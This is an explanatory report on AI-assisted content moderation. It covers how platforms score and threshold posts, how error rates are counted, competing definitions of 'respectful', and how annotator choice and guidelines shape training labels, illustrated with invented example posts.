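# Respectful content moderation as an objective for AI systems: definitions, measurement, trade-offs and the evidence on retraining

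## How online moderation works and where AI models enter it

Content moderation means deciding whether a post stays up, carries a label, ranks lower in feeds or comes down. Almost every site that lets the public write does some of it, from newspaper comment sections to Facebook. Platforms moderate to combat fraud, terrorism, drug sales and much else. They also moderate to keep discussion respectful, so that insults and threats don't drive people away. On several of the largest platforms, software now makes most of these decisions, and increasingly that software is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

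Platforms mostly enforce their own rules. Laws forbid some posts and, in some jurisdictions, limit what a platform may remove, but according to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 were made under platforms' own terms and conditions. Companies therefore usually write the rules about respect and can change them.

### One post, from rule to appeal

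Suppose someone writes "Only an idiot would vote for this" under a news story about a town's parking plan. (The post is invented, and so are its scores.)

Moderation starts before anything is posted, with a written policy that defines which posts are violations and which are exceptions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explains in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that its bullying policy permits harsher criticism of public figures than of private individuals. Under that policy, the councillor who proposed the parking plan gets less protection than a neighbour who likes it. The comment names neither of them. Whether it is disrespectful or just blunt depends on the definition of "respectful", which varies from person to person.

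A model then gives the post a score, such as 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Depending on the model, the score may estimate the chance that the post breaks the policy or the chance that a reader would find it rude. Perspective API, a widely used scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit is winding down, estimates roughly the latter. The two estimates can differ because a rude post can easily be within the rules.

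The system then compares the score with a threshold and acts if the score is higher. A platform can have more than one threshold. If it removes posts above 0.95 and ranks them lower above 0.7, the parking comment moves down the thread but stays readable. Someone at the company, not the model, chooses the thresholds. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced two changes that a company can make without improving its model. Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content", according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press, and for less serious violations it would stop scanning and wait for someone to report the post.

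Human reviewers may check posts with middling scores or posts that users have reported. Meta relies on user reports particularly for bullying, because whether a post is bullying often depends on who is talking to whom. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Meta also planned to involve several reviewers more often in deciding whether to remove a post.

If the platform removes or restricts the comment, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires it to send the comment's author a "statement of reasons" that cites the legal ground or the term of service, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The author can then appeal. Since the law took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, by the Commission's count. That percentage isn't an error rate for all moderation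 decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. Worldwide, TikTok removed about 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstated videos amount to just under 5% of removals, which leaves out mistaken removals that nobody reviewed again.

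### Counting the errors

A moderation system can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful flag (a false positive) is an acceptable post that the system treats as a violation. A missed violation (a false negative) is a violating post that it treats as acceptable. Here is a made-up system judging 100 posts:

| | System flags it | System leaves it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post violates the policy | 8 | 2 (missed violations) | 10 |
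| Post is acceptable | 4 (wrongful flags) | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of all posts that are violations, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of violations that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a system with very high precision but very low recall has a low F1.

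Accuracy, the share of all posts judged correctly, is 94% here, but a system that flagged nothing would still score 90%.

With a higher threshold, the system might flag only six posts, five of them violations. Precision would then rise to 83% and recall would fall to 50%. For a given model, reducing wrongful flags generally means missing more violations.

Meta's January 2025 change looks like this trade-off at full scale. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of violating content stayed largely unchanged in most areas. The exceptions included bullying and harassment, which rose on Facebook along with violent content, while total removals fell, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. This isn't a clean experiment, because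 Meta also relaxed some of its rules in the same period.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of posts that are violations. If the system in the table reviewed 1,000 posts of which only 10 were violations, with the same error rates, it would still catch 8 of them. But it would also wrongly flag 4 in every 90 acceptable posts, which is 44 of the 990. Its precision would fall from 67% to 15% although the model hadn't changed. Real prevalence can be lower still. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that violent and graphic content made up 0.20 to 0.21% of post views, rather than of posts, on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. A precision figure from a test set that is half violations is therefore a poor guide to precision on a live platform.

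The choice of denominator can also make the same mistakes look large or small. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which means about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both statements are true, but the first matters more to someone whose post was removed. By mid-2026 Meta reported precision of around 91% and 92%. None of these figures measure how many violations the company missed.

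Recall figures are available in the reports that the Digital Services Act requires. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight large platforms gave for their automated systems in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52, so its automation missed about half of the violations. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy on users' content but a recall of 0.0015, about what a filter that flags almost nothing would score.

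TikTok's recall is much higher, at 0.938. But Social Media Today reported the same number, 93.8%, as the share of violating content that TikTok's automation handled without human review. If TikTok entered that share as its recall, the figure measures how machines and staff divided the work and leaves out violations that nobody found. The company's accuracy figures are also hard to compare. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and the figure for the following half-year was 91.8%. A drop that large looks more like a change in what TikTok counted than a sharp decline in its models' performance, though the figures alone aren't enough to tell.

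### From word lists to models that read the rules

The oldest automated method is a list of forbidden words. It is cheap to run and predictable, but it makes obvious mistakes. A list that includes "idiot" flags the parking comment along with every mention of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, and it lets through "people like you shouldn't have a vote".

Trained classifiers came next. Engineers collect posts that people have labelled as violations or not, and the model learns which patterns of language go with each label. Such systems typically learn to predict what a human moderator would do (Wisniak, 2025, *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*). The model learns the policy only through the labels, so changing a rule requires new labels and retraining. Many platforms rushed to adopt automated moderation in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic (York and McSherry, 2026, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*).

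Developers can give a language model the written policy as an instruction each time it judges a post, without retraining it. This is called policy prompting. In principle, developers can then change a rule by editing a paragraph of the policy.

The alternative is targeted retraining, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples or rewards to change one kind of behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is paired with the desired answer, such as a post with the verdict "violation". In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and the training process rewards them according to their quality. A guard model is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, often to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Wisniak notes that most platforms that use language models fine-tune one of a few shared base models. A bias in a base model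 therefore reaches every platform that doesn't correct for it.

Automated systems now make nearly all of TikTok's removals in the EU. Social Media Today reported that the platform took down around 104 million uploads there in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderation staff in the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

Meta (2026) also announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over more enforcement over the next few years and that it would rely less on outside contractors, while people would keep the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. In June the Financial Times reported that the change was ahead of schedule. Other outlets' accounts of that story differ. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that AI handles half of all review tasks,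 with a target of 90% by the end of the year. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) reports that language models had replaced about half of the requests for human review, and that cuts above 90% were possible for some types of content. The second account is narrower and safer to rely on. Even on that account, AI is taking over cases that Meta used to send to people, in addition to those its older filters already handled.

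Other platforms' use of automation is less clear than the law intended. In the EU's public database of moderation decisions, Trujillo and colleagues found that X had marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation and practically all as made on the day the post appeared, which they call implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but classed none of their decisions in the database as fully automated.

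People disagree about whether the new systems judge better than the people they replace. In Meta's early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. But most of the results Meta published in March concern solicitation, scams and impersonation, where tone is rarely the issue. In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Both sides could be right, since an average can improve while the hard cases get worse. In the spring, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had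 asked for the test results to be made public, with evidence of how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

### Respect as an objective

For a model to "keep discussion respectful", someone has to choose a definition of respect, then a measure that stands in for that definition, and then how many wrongful flags are acceptable for each violation caught. The system in the table made four wrongful flags and caught eight violations. With the higher threshold, it made one wrongful flag and caught five violations. Which threshold is better depends on how bad it is to suppress an acceptable post compared with leaving an abusive one up.

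The measure is usually narrower than the definition. Meta's figure for the prevalence of bullying counts only cases that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of context or meaning. A team could halve that figure without reducing the cruelty that only its target would notice. The figure can also change because of how it is measured. When measured bullying rose on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, Meta attributed the rise largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which altered how they labelled the sample. Meta also announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI would now help measure prevalence. If similar models remove posts and estimate how many bad ones remain, the estimate will leave out the bad posts that all of them miss.

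Training makes this gap matter more. A model is trained on labels or rewards, not on respect itself, and the process strengthens whatever raises the score. If the labels are moderators' past decisions, the model gets better at predicting those decisions, including the ones made by moderators who were tired or had ten seconds per post. Meta has taken roughly this course. According to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026), the company moved from Google's Gemini to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions, while employing fewer and fewer of those moderators. The new model may well agree with moderators more often than its predecessor did, but whether that makes the moderation better, and for whom, is a separate question.

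## What "respectful" can mean in a moderation rule

The parking comment, "Only an idiot would vote for this", breaks a rule that defines respect as good manners. It is probably acceptable if respect means treating the plan's supporters as people with an equal say, since its author mocks their judgement but doesn't dispute their right to vote.

Pettit, in *A Conversive Theory of Respect*, distinguishes the respect that people owe one another as equals from the esteem someone earns in science or sport, and from the deference a Mafia boss demands. Moderation rules and tools use "respectful" in at least four senses, and a single platform often uses several without saying which it means.

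### No rudeness

The best-known tool for scoring manners is Jigsaw's Perspective API. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. This definition combines a comment's manner with its effect, but a polite comment can make someone leave, and friends can swear at each other without either leaving. The labels behind the scores record raters' impressions, not whether anyone actually left. Jigsaw will close the service after 31 December 2026, but its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* mentions other tools that Perspective inspired, so the definition may well remain in use.

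Researchers usually measure rudeness by listing its signs. Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, counted a message as impolite if it contained even one item from a list that included name-calling, vulgarity, sarcasm, shouting in capitals, hyperbole such as "outrageous", and synonyms for lying such as "hoax". A person or a model can check for most of these signs without taking a side in the argument. But the list also includes words people need when they accuse someone of wrongdoing.

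### Equal standing

Papacharissi drew up that list to argue that manners matter less than people think. In her example, a driver who cuts someone off is rude but does no lasting harm to democracy. She used "uncivil" only for messages that threatened democracy, threatened other people's rights or stereotyped a group. Of 268 messages from ten political newsgroups, 59 were impolite, 38 were uncivil in her sense, and only 17 were both.

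Her terms can be confusing, because most later researchers use "incivility" for rudeness itself. Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* also uses the word this way, and calls the more serious offence "intolerance". Rossini treats incivility as a matter of tone, so deleting the swear word or the name-calling makes a comment civil without changing its substance. A comment is intolerant because of its substance, even if it contains no rude words. One of Rossini's examples is the claim that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote. Rossini counts hate speech as one type of intolerance.

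The moral idea behind the distinction appears in Kant, who held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), that everyone has a duty to acknowledge every other person as a moral equal, whatever that person's merits. Meta's *Community Standards* state the idea plainly under the heading "Dignity", where the company says it believes that "all people are equal in dignity and rights".

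Uncivil tone and intolerant substance often occurred separately in Rossini's study of comments on Brazilian political news stories from 2015. Two coders read 12,330 comments from Facebook and the news sites themselves, and judged 37.8% uncivil and 7.8% intolerant. Nearly half of the intolerant comments (48%) were civil, and only 10.8% of the uncivil ones were intolerant.

If a platform used a flawless rudeness detector to find intolerance in those comments, the detector's recall would be 52% and its precision about 11%. More training on the same rudeness labels wouldn't help, because the detector would already match them perfectly.

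In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,030 memes separately for tone and content and found much more overlap between incivility and intolerance. They judged 31% of the memes both uncivil and intolerant, 13% uncivil but tolerant, and 6% civil but intolerant. On those memes, the same imaginary detector would have 84% recall and 70% precision. But the memes come from a benchmark whose makers curated it as a hard test, and over a third of them are intolerant. Rossini's figures are probably closer to those of an ordinary comment section, at least in Brazil.

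A rule about equal standing still needs someone to decide which claims deny it. The benchmark that Herrmann and colleagues relabelled already had a single label, "hateful", which covered 92% of the memes they classed as racist but only 35% of those they classed as politically intolerant, such as memes that call for the elimination of political actors. The choice to leave out most of the politically intolerant memes may be defensible, but the benchmark's documentation doesn't mention it, so a team could train a model on the data without knowing about it.

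### Positive respect

A comment can be free of rudeness and intolerance without showing respect, such as a reply that just says "No." Positive respect requires some sign of regard for the other person, such as thanking them or granting that they have a point.

Much of the theory comes from research on politeness. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose work Papacharissi summarises, described a "positive face", a person's wish that at least some others find their wants desirable. Thanks and agreement satisfy that wish. Rob Voigt and colleagues measured such gestures in a 2017 study of police body-camera footage from Oakland, California. They had people rate how respectful officers' remarks were, then built a model that predicted the ratings from features such as apologies, thanks and formal titles. By that measure, officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to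 white ones.

Jigsaw and Simon Fraser University published 12,000 news comments that annotators had marked for their positive contributions to a conversation, along with models that recognise constructive comments. Jigsaw's stated aim was to promote comments that contribute, as well as filter out bad ones. Perspective API also has an experimental attribute called "respect". Ranking comments seems the right use for these tools, since a platform could not sensibly delete every comment that makes no positive contribution.

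Positive respect has drawbacks even as a way of ranking. Papacharissi cites a 1997 study by Thomas Holtgraves, in which people who followed norms of positive politeness kept to safe topics, hedged their opinions and expressed token agreement. A feed that rewards those habits could end up with less disagreement, even if it was meant to help people disagree well. Courtesy is also easy to fake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who disdains adults but behaves respectfully toward a friend's parents in a scheme to get the car.

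### Fair process

A platform can also respect, or fail to respect, the person whose post it removes. Laws and institutions can express respect or disrespect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, giving the examples of laws against torture, which express respect for persons, and slavery, which is profoundly disrespectful of them. There is also a practical reason to care. Research on procedural justice, which the psychologist Tom Tyler did much to establish, finds that people more readily accept an unwelcome decision from the police or a court if they had a chance to speak and the authority treated them fairly.

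In moderation, fair process means telling people what happened to their posts, giving reasons and hearing appeals. EU law already requires platforms to give reasons. Meta lets people appeal its decisions "unless there are extreme safety concerns". The social network Bluesky expanded the disputes section of its terms in 2025 to prioritize informal resolution, according to its *Updated Terms and Policies*, though the company keeps the final decision about any post or account.

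Fair process is compatible with almost any content rule, including a terrible one. A platform could delete all criticism of its owner and still send each critic a prompt, courteous and clear explanation.

### Five posts

The posts in this table are invented. The last column shows what fair process would require if the platform acted on each post, since fair process doesn't determine whether a post should stay up.

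| Post | No rudeness | Equal standing | Positive respect | Fair process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a stranger: "You're an idiot and nobody asked you." | Violation | Acceptable | Low | A notice that identifies the insult |
| "With the greatest respect to our Roma neighbours, might the pool be happier without them?" | Acceptable | Violation | High on wording, none on substance | Reasons that explain why polite wording didn't save it |
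| One lesbian to another, a close friend: "Happy birthday, you old dyke" | Violation on the words alone | Acceptable | Fairly high, since it is affectionate | An appeal where she can explain who the friend is |
| "A man yelled 'go back where you came from' at my mum today. Shame on him." | Acceptable to a reader who notices the quotation | Acceptable | Low | A second look by someone who reads the whole post |
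| "The minister lied about the flood money." | Violation on many researchers' lists | Acceptable | Low | A reason better than "the minister complained" |

A no-rudeness rule prohibits the insult and allows the pool post, while an equal-standing rule does the opposite. Changing the threshold on a rudeness score won't reconcile them, because the pool post scores below nearly every heated argument on the site, and a threshold low enough to catch it would catch those arguments too. A positive-respect rule could make matters worse, because a model that has learned to reward courteous phrases might rank the pool post above the other four.

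The birthday message and the quoted abuse pose a different problem, which is missing context. Hardly anyone who knew the circumstances would call either disrespectful, but a moderator or model often sees only a single post and has to infer who the speaker is and what she means. Audits have found that classifiers often misclassify reclaimed slurs.

The charge against the minister is a violation only under no rudeness. Rossini's coders, like Papacharissi's, counted accusations of lying as a mark of bad tone. Neither scholar wanted such comments removed. They were counting rudeness in order to argue that much of it is harmless, so a platform that borrowed their lists as a removal rule would turn their argument upside down. (None of the four definitions depends on whether the minister did lie, which is presumably what most readers would want to know.)

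### The wording of real rules

The "Respect Others" principle in Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025) begins, "We do not allow harassment, bullying, hate speech, or discrimination." Respect here mostly means equal standing, with protection for individuals added. The rules under a separate heading, "Respectful Discourse", concern threats and violence. Ordinary insults count mainly as a pattern, so one "You're an idiot" to a stranger doesn't clearly break these rules. An account may face restrictions if a high number or proportion of its posts are "extreme or repeated personal attacks", or if it posts mainly to provoke or belittle people.

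Bluesky also attaches labels to posts, and these separate rudeness from intolerance. The label "rude" covers posts that are "rude or impolite, including crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose". The label "intolerant" covers "discrimination against protected groups". In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected the public record of these labels for 2025 and the labelled posts they could still retrieve. They counted 219,712 posts labelled rude and 38,021 labelled intolerant.

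By default, Bluesky hides rude posts from people's feeds but shows intolerant posts behind a warning that readers can click past. Users can change both settings. These defaults look backwards to anyone who, like Rossini, considers intolerance worse than rudeness. The reason may be that Bluesky takes down the worst intolerant posts and labels the rest.

The words "without constructive purpose" are meant to exempt blunt but useful comments, and they leave a lot to judgement. Singh and colleagues reviewed 112 of the posts labelled rude and agreed that only 51% were harmful, compared with 67% of intolerant posts and 89% of threats. Nearly all the rude posts were replies, and the reviewers saw them without the conversation, so this doesn't show that Bluesky's moderators were wrong half the time. It does suggest that people can decide little from the wording alone. A language model may face the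 same difficulty with the prompts described in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), which are built around Bluesky's sentence and ask for a yes or a no.

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, as it stood in late November 2026, is about equal standing. It forbids "direct attacks against people — rather than concepts or institutions" over characteristics such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. It doesn't cover calling a stranger an idiot for some other reason, although Meta has a separate policy on bullying. The pool post violates the policy because it calls for denying a group access to a physical space, which is prohibited with no exception for polite wording.

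The policy also has exceptions that allow some arguments for exclusion. People can argue for keeping one sex out of certain bathrooms and sports, or for keeping women out of certain military, police or teaching jobs. They can also argue for keeping gay people out of those jobs if they base the argument on religious belief. In January 2025 Meta added a sentence that permits "allegations of mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation, as Fortune (2025) reported. At the same time it deleted a statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion", though the policy's definition of a slur still contains similar words.

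Mastodon's *Community Standards* also start from dignity, but they prohibit "subtle dogwhistles designed to demean or exclude" and treat arguing against the use of someone's correct pronouns as a violation. A post that calls transgender people mentally ill is therefore permitted on Facebook and forbidden under Mastodon's standards, though both organisations say they protect people's dignity. Moderation is still political when respect means equal standing rather than good manners, and if anything the politics are more visible, because someone has to write down which exclusions are legitimate opinions.

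Meta permits reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse "where the speaker's intention is clear". Where it is unclear, the company "may remove content", so doubt counts against the speaker. The Oversight Board has tended to favour the speaker. In 2025 it allowed a drag performer's use of a word with anti-gay origins to stay up, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'*. Its co-chair Paolo Carozza said the Board would presume "a good and reasonable use" of such a word, but acknowledged that no rule could capture every way people use the same word. Which presumption a rule adopts matters a great deal for software that judges posts one at a time, because the intention behind a short post is often unclear.

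### The dispute over civility rules

Supporters of policing tone argue first that it is neutral, because a moderator can remove insults without taking a view on immigration or taxes, and can apply the same rule to a socialist and a nationalist. Papacharissi quotes a description of this ideal from Kathleen Hall Jamieson's research on the US Congress, in which members treat their differences as philosophical, not personal, and presume that opposing views are legitimate even if wrong. Supporters also argue that rudeness harms people other than its target. In *Negative Impact of Online Political Incivility on Willingness to See Political Comments* (2024), a survey experiment in Japan, opponents of the Kishida government were less willing to read opposing opinions after an uncivil comment than after a civil one. This support is modest, because the other groups of participants showed no similar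 tendency.

Critics answer that a tone rule also removes arguments. In Rossini's study of Brazilian comments, uncivil commenters were about 61% more likely to give reasons for their opinions, and incivility was more common where people disagreed. Her coders counted any attempt at an explanation as a reason, so the figure doesn't measure the quality of the arguments, but it is evidence against the idea that rude comments are just noise. Her contrast between incivility and intolerance is less secure, because she had predicted that intolerance would be rarer where people disagreed and the analysis found no significant relationship.

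The more serious objection is that people with status largely decide what counts as civil and can use the standard against those who complain about them. Rossini points to protest movements whose opponents dismissed them as uncivil, and advises taking calls for online civility "with a grain of salt". Papacharissi draws on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argued that the polite public sphere of the past was a place for privileged men to practise governing, and on the historian Michael Schudson, who wrote that "democracy may require withdrawal from civility itself". Some users share the worry. More than 14,000 people commented on Bluesky's draft guidelines, and the company's *Building Healthier Social Media* acknowledges concerns about the effect on "traditionally marginalized voices". Bluesky then announced more enforcement against harassment and toxic content.

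Defenders of civility rules fairly reply that people without power also need protection from abuse. Papacharissi herself notes that flaming in an Indian newsgroup frequently deterred or intimidated people who might have joined in. Rossini (2021), in *More Than Just Shouting?*, found that much of the vitriol in online comments targets politicians and comes with justified opinions. A rule that bans insults against other participants but allows harsh criticism of politicians would protect ordinary users and keep much of that speech up. Meta's bullying policy already moves in this direction by giving public figures less protection.

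That reply deals with the minister, but not with a Roma resident who reads the pool post and answers, "You're a racist idiot." She has insulted another participant, so a platform that enforces only good manners would remove her reply and leave the post that provoked it. A platform that enforces only equal standing would do the opposite. A platform with both rules could remove both posts, but she might reasonably object to being treated as an equal offender. An appeal would help her, and so would Bluesky's attention to patterns, since one outburst isn't a habit. But to make any allowance for her in the first decision, a moderator has to see what she was answering, and a model that scores each post in isolation doesn't have that context.

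## How human judgments become training labels

Developers usually train and test a moderation classifier on posts that people have labelled. The developers decide which posts to include, what to ask about them, whom to ask and how to handle disagreements. Any of these decisions can change what the model learns to treat as disrespect.

### Choosing the posts

Violations are rare on most platforms, so if developers chose posts at random, annotators (the people who label example posts) would spend most of their time on harmless ones. Researchers often look for difficult material instead. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) started with 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people, and used a language model to write comments before and after them. About 40% of the resulting posts were toxic, far more than in an ordinary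 comment section. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) chose half of their 4,554 comments because they were likely to be ambiguous.

This is a sensible use of annotators' time. But people will disagree more about posts collected this way than about the posts on a live site, and the training data will lack any kind of abuse that the search missed.

### Writing the guidelines

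The same person can answer "Do you find this hateful?" and "Does this break our rule?" differently for the same post. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls guidelines descriptive if annotators are meant to give their own view, and prescriptive if they are meant to apply a rule even if they disagree with it.

In one experiment, three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts under different instructions. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They agreed 74% of the time on average, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.) The second group had detailed guidelines and reached 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. The third group had only a short definition of hate speech, and its kappa of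 0.15 was no better than the first group's.

Kappa matters because raw agreement can make a dataset look more reliable than it is. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers social media posts about US elections, annotators agreed on 91% of hate speech judgments but had an average kappa of only 0.32. Presumably most posts were clearly not hate speech, so annotators easily agreed on them.

Short definitions had slightly more effect in the study by Davani and colleagues, who gave half of their participants a definition of extremely offensive language. The definition reduced the differences between world regions but didn't eliminate them.

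*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends detailed, prescriptive guidelines for moderation. A platform that removes posts under a written rule has good reason to want them, because two people who post the same thing should get the same verdict. When annotators disagree, the developers learn that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap. Outsiders can read the rule and dispute it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) has annotators record which guideline they relied on for each post, which should make it easier to trace a bad label to a bad rule. The developers of CoPE, a model trained to apply written policies, also relied on exact rules.

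If annotators are asked for their own view of the invented post about Roma neighbours and the pool, they may well disagree. They are likely to disagree much less if they apply Meta's rule on access to physical spaces. The birthday message to "you old dyke" is harder to label, because annotators cannot learn what the sender intended from a guideline, however long.

Annotators can also agree and still be wrong. If twenty people consistently apply a bad rule, their labels won't show that they objected to it. Descriptive labels do preserve objections. A platform can use them to learn that a proposed rule will seem absurd to the people it is meant to protect, and to identify posts that are too contested for a machine to decide alone. But they are expensive, because capturing a representative range of opinion can require dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each post, by Röttger and colleagues'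 estimate. A dissenting label could also be a mistake rather than a sincere opinion.

Descriptive labels seem better suited to deciding what the rule should be, and prescriptive labels to enforcing it. Röttger and colleagues criticise most datasets for following neither approach properly. The datasets' creators leave annotators room for personal judgement but don't set out to record it, so the labels are neither consistent applications of a rule nor a usable survey of opinion.

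### Choosing the annotators

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their own beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. The more an annotator endorsed racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.51, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). Conservatives also found these posts less offensive than liberals did (−0.37). Annotators' race mattered less. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white annotators didn't differ significantly on the posts in African American English.

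These correlations are based on five posts of each type. The researchers also had 173 people label 571 posts, with six annotators per post, which is closer to how teams build real datasets. The correlations with racist beliefs in this larger set were in the same direction, though some were only borderline significant.

Although conservative annotators were more lenient on some posts, they rated the swearing as more offensive, and in the larger set of posts they also rated African American English as more offensive and more racist. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, annotators further to the right were somewhat more likely to label election posts as hate speech. Recruiting more conservatives might therefore lead to fewer flags on anti-Black posts and more on African American English and swearing, with little change in the total.

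Nationality also affects ratings, but much less than differences between individuals do. Davani and colleagues collected ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average offensiveness rating ranged from 0.80 in both Oceania and the region covering China and its neighbours to 1.19 in Arab countries. Country explained only 2.9% of the variance in ratings and region another 0.7%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm tended to give higher ratings. All participants read English well, so the study may understate the differences between countries.

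*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), by contrast, found that differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in a dataset labelled for sexism. Demographics and leftover error accounted for the other 8%. The choice of posts may explain much of the contrast, since it matters less who labels a dataset when most cases are obvious, and Davani and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous comments.

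The DICES dataset has an unusually large number of judgments for each item, though the items are conversations with a chatbot rather than posts. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations for safety, and the dataset kept the ratings of the 104 whose work seemed reliable. In one conversation, a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. A majority vote among the white raters alone would not have labelled the conversation unsafe.

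That example is atypical. In a larger set of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race by itself, but race and gender together did matter. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation as unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to see a problem. The estimate for East Asian women is uncertain because the study had only about two dozen East Asian raters of any gender.

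For a rule about respect, it may matter more whether the annotator belongs to the group that a post is about. Suvarna and colleagues recruited 828 annotators and collected six labels per post, three from members of the group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Overall, outsiders labelled more posts toxic than members did, particularly posts about women, Jews and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asians, however, outsiders more often overlooked insults that members noticed. Adding members to the annotator pool can therefore reduce wrongful flags as well as missed violations.

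Two studies differ on how much demographics can explain. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined posts on which annotators split into opposing camps, and found that the split was linked to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of its datasets. The effect of age varied by dataset. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only individual characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in every test were whether the annotator minded seeing the post and whether they thought it should come down. Both are attitudes to the post itself, which makes the finding nearly circular, since people who want a post removed will tend to call it toxic. Still, it suggests that demographic quotas are a crude way of getting a range of opinions.

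Researchers often can't check an existing dataset for these effects. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed hate speech datasets and found that 78 of them, more than half, reported nothing about annotators' demographics, and only three reported political leanings. Jigsaw's annotation for Perspective API is also poorly documented.

### Merging the judgments

Suppose twelve people label the post about the pool. Three are Roma, and all three flag it. Two of the other nine flag it. Twelve other people label the birthday message. Three are lesbians, and none of them flag it. Seven of the other nine flag it.

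| Way of merging | Pool post | Birthday message |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5 of 12 flag it, so it passes | 7 of 12 flag it, so it counts as a violation |
| Share who flag | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Panel drawn half from each group | (2/9 + 3/3) ÷ 2 = 61%, so it counts as a violation | (7/9 + 0/3) ÷ 2 = 39%, so it passes |

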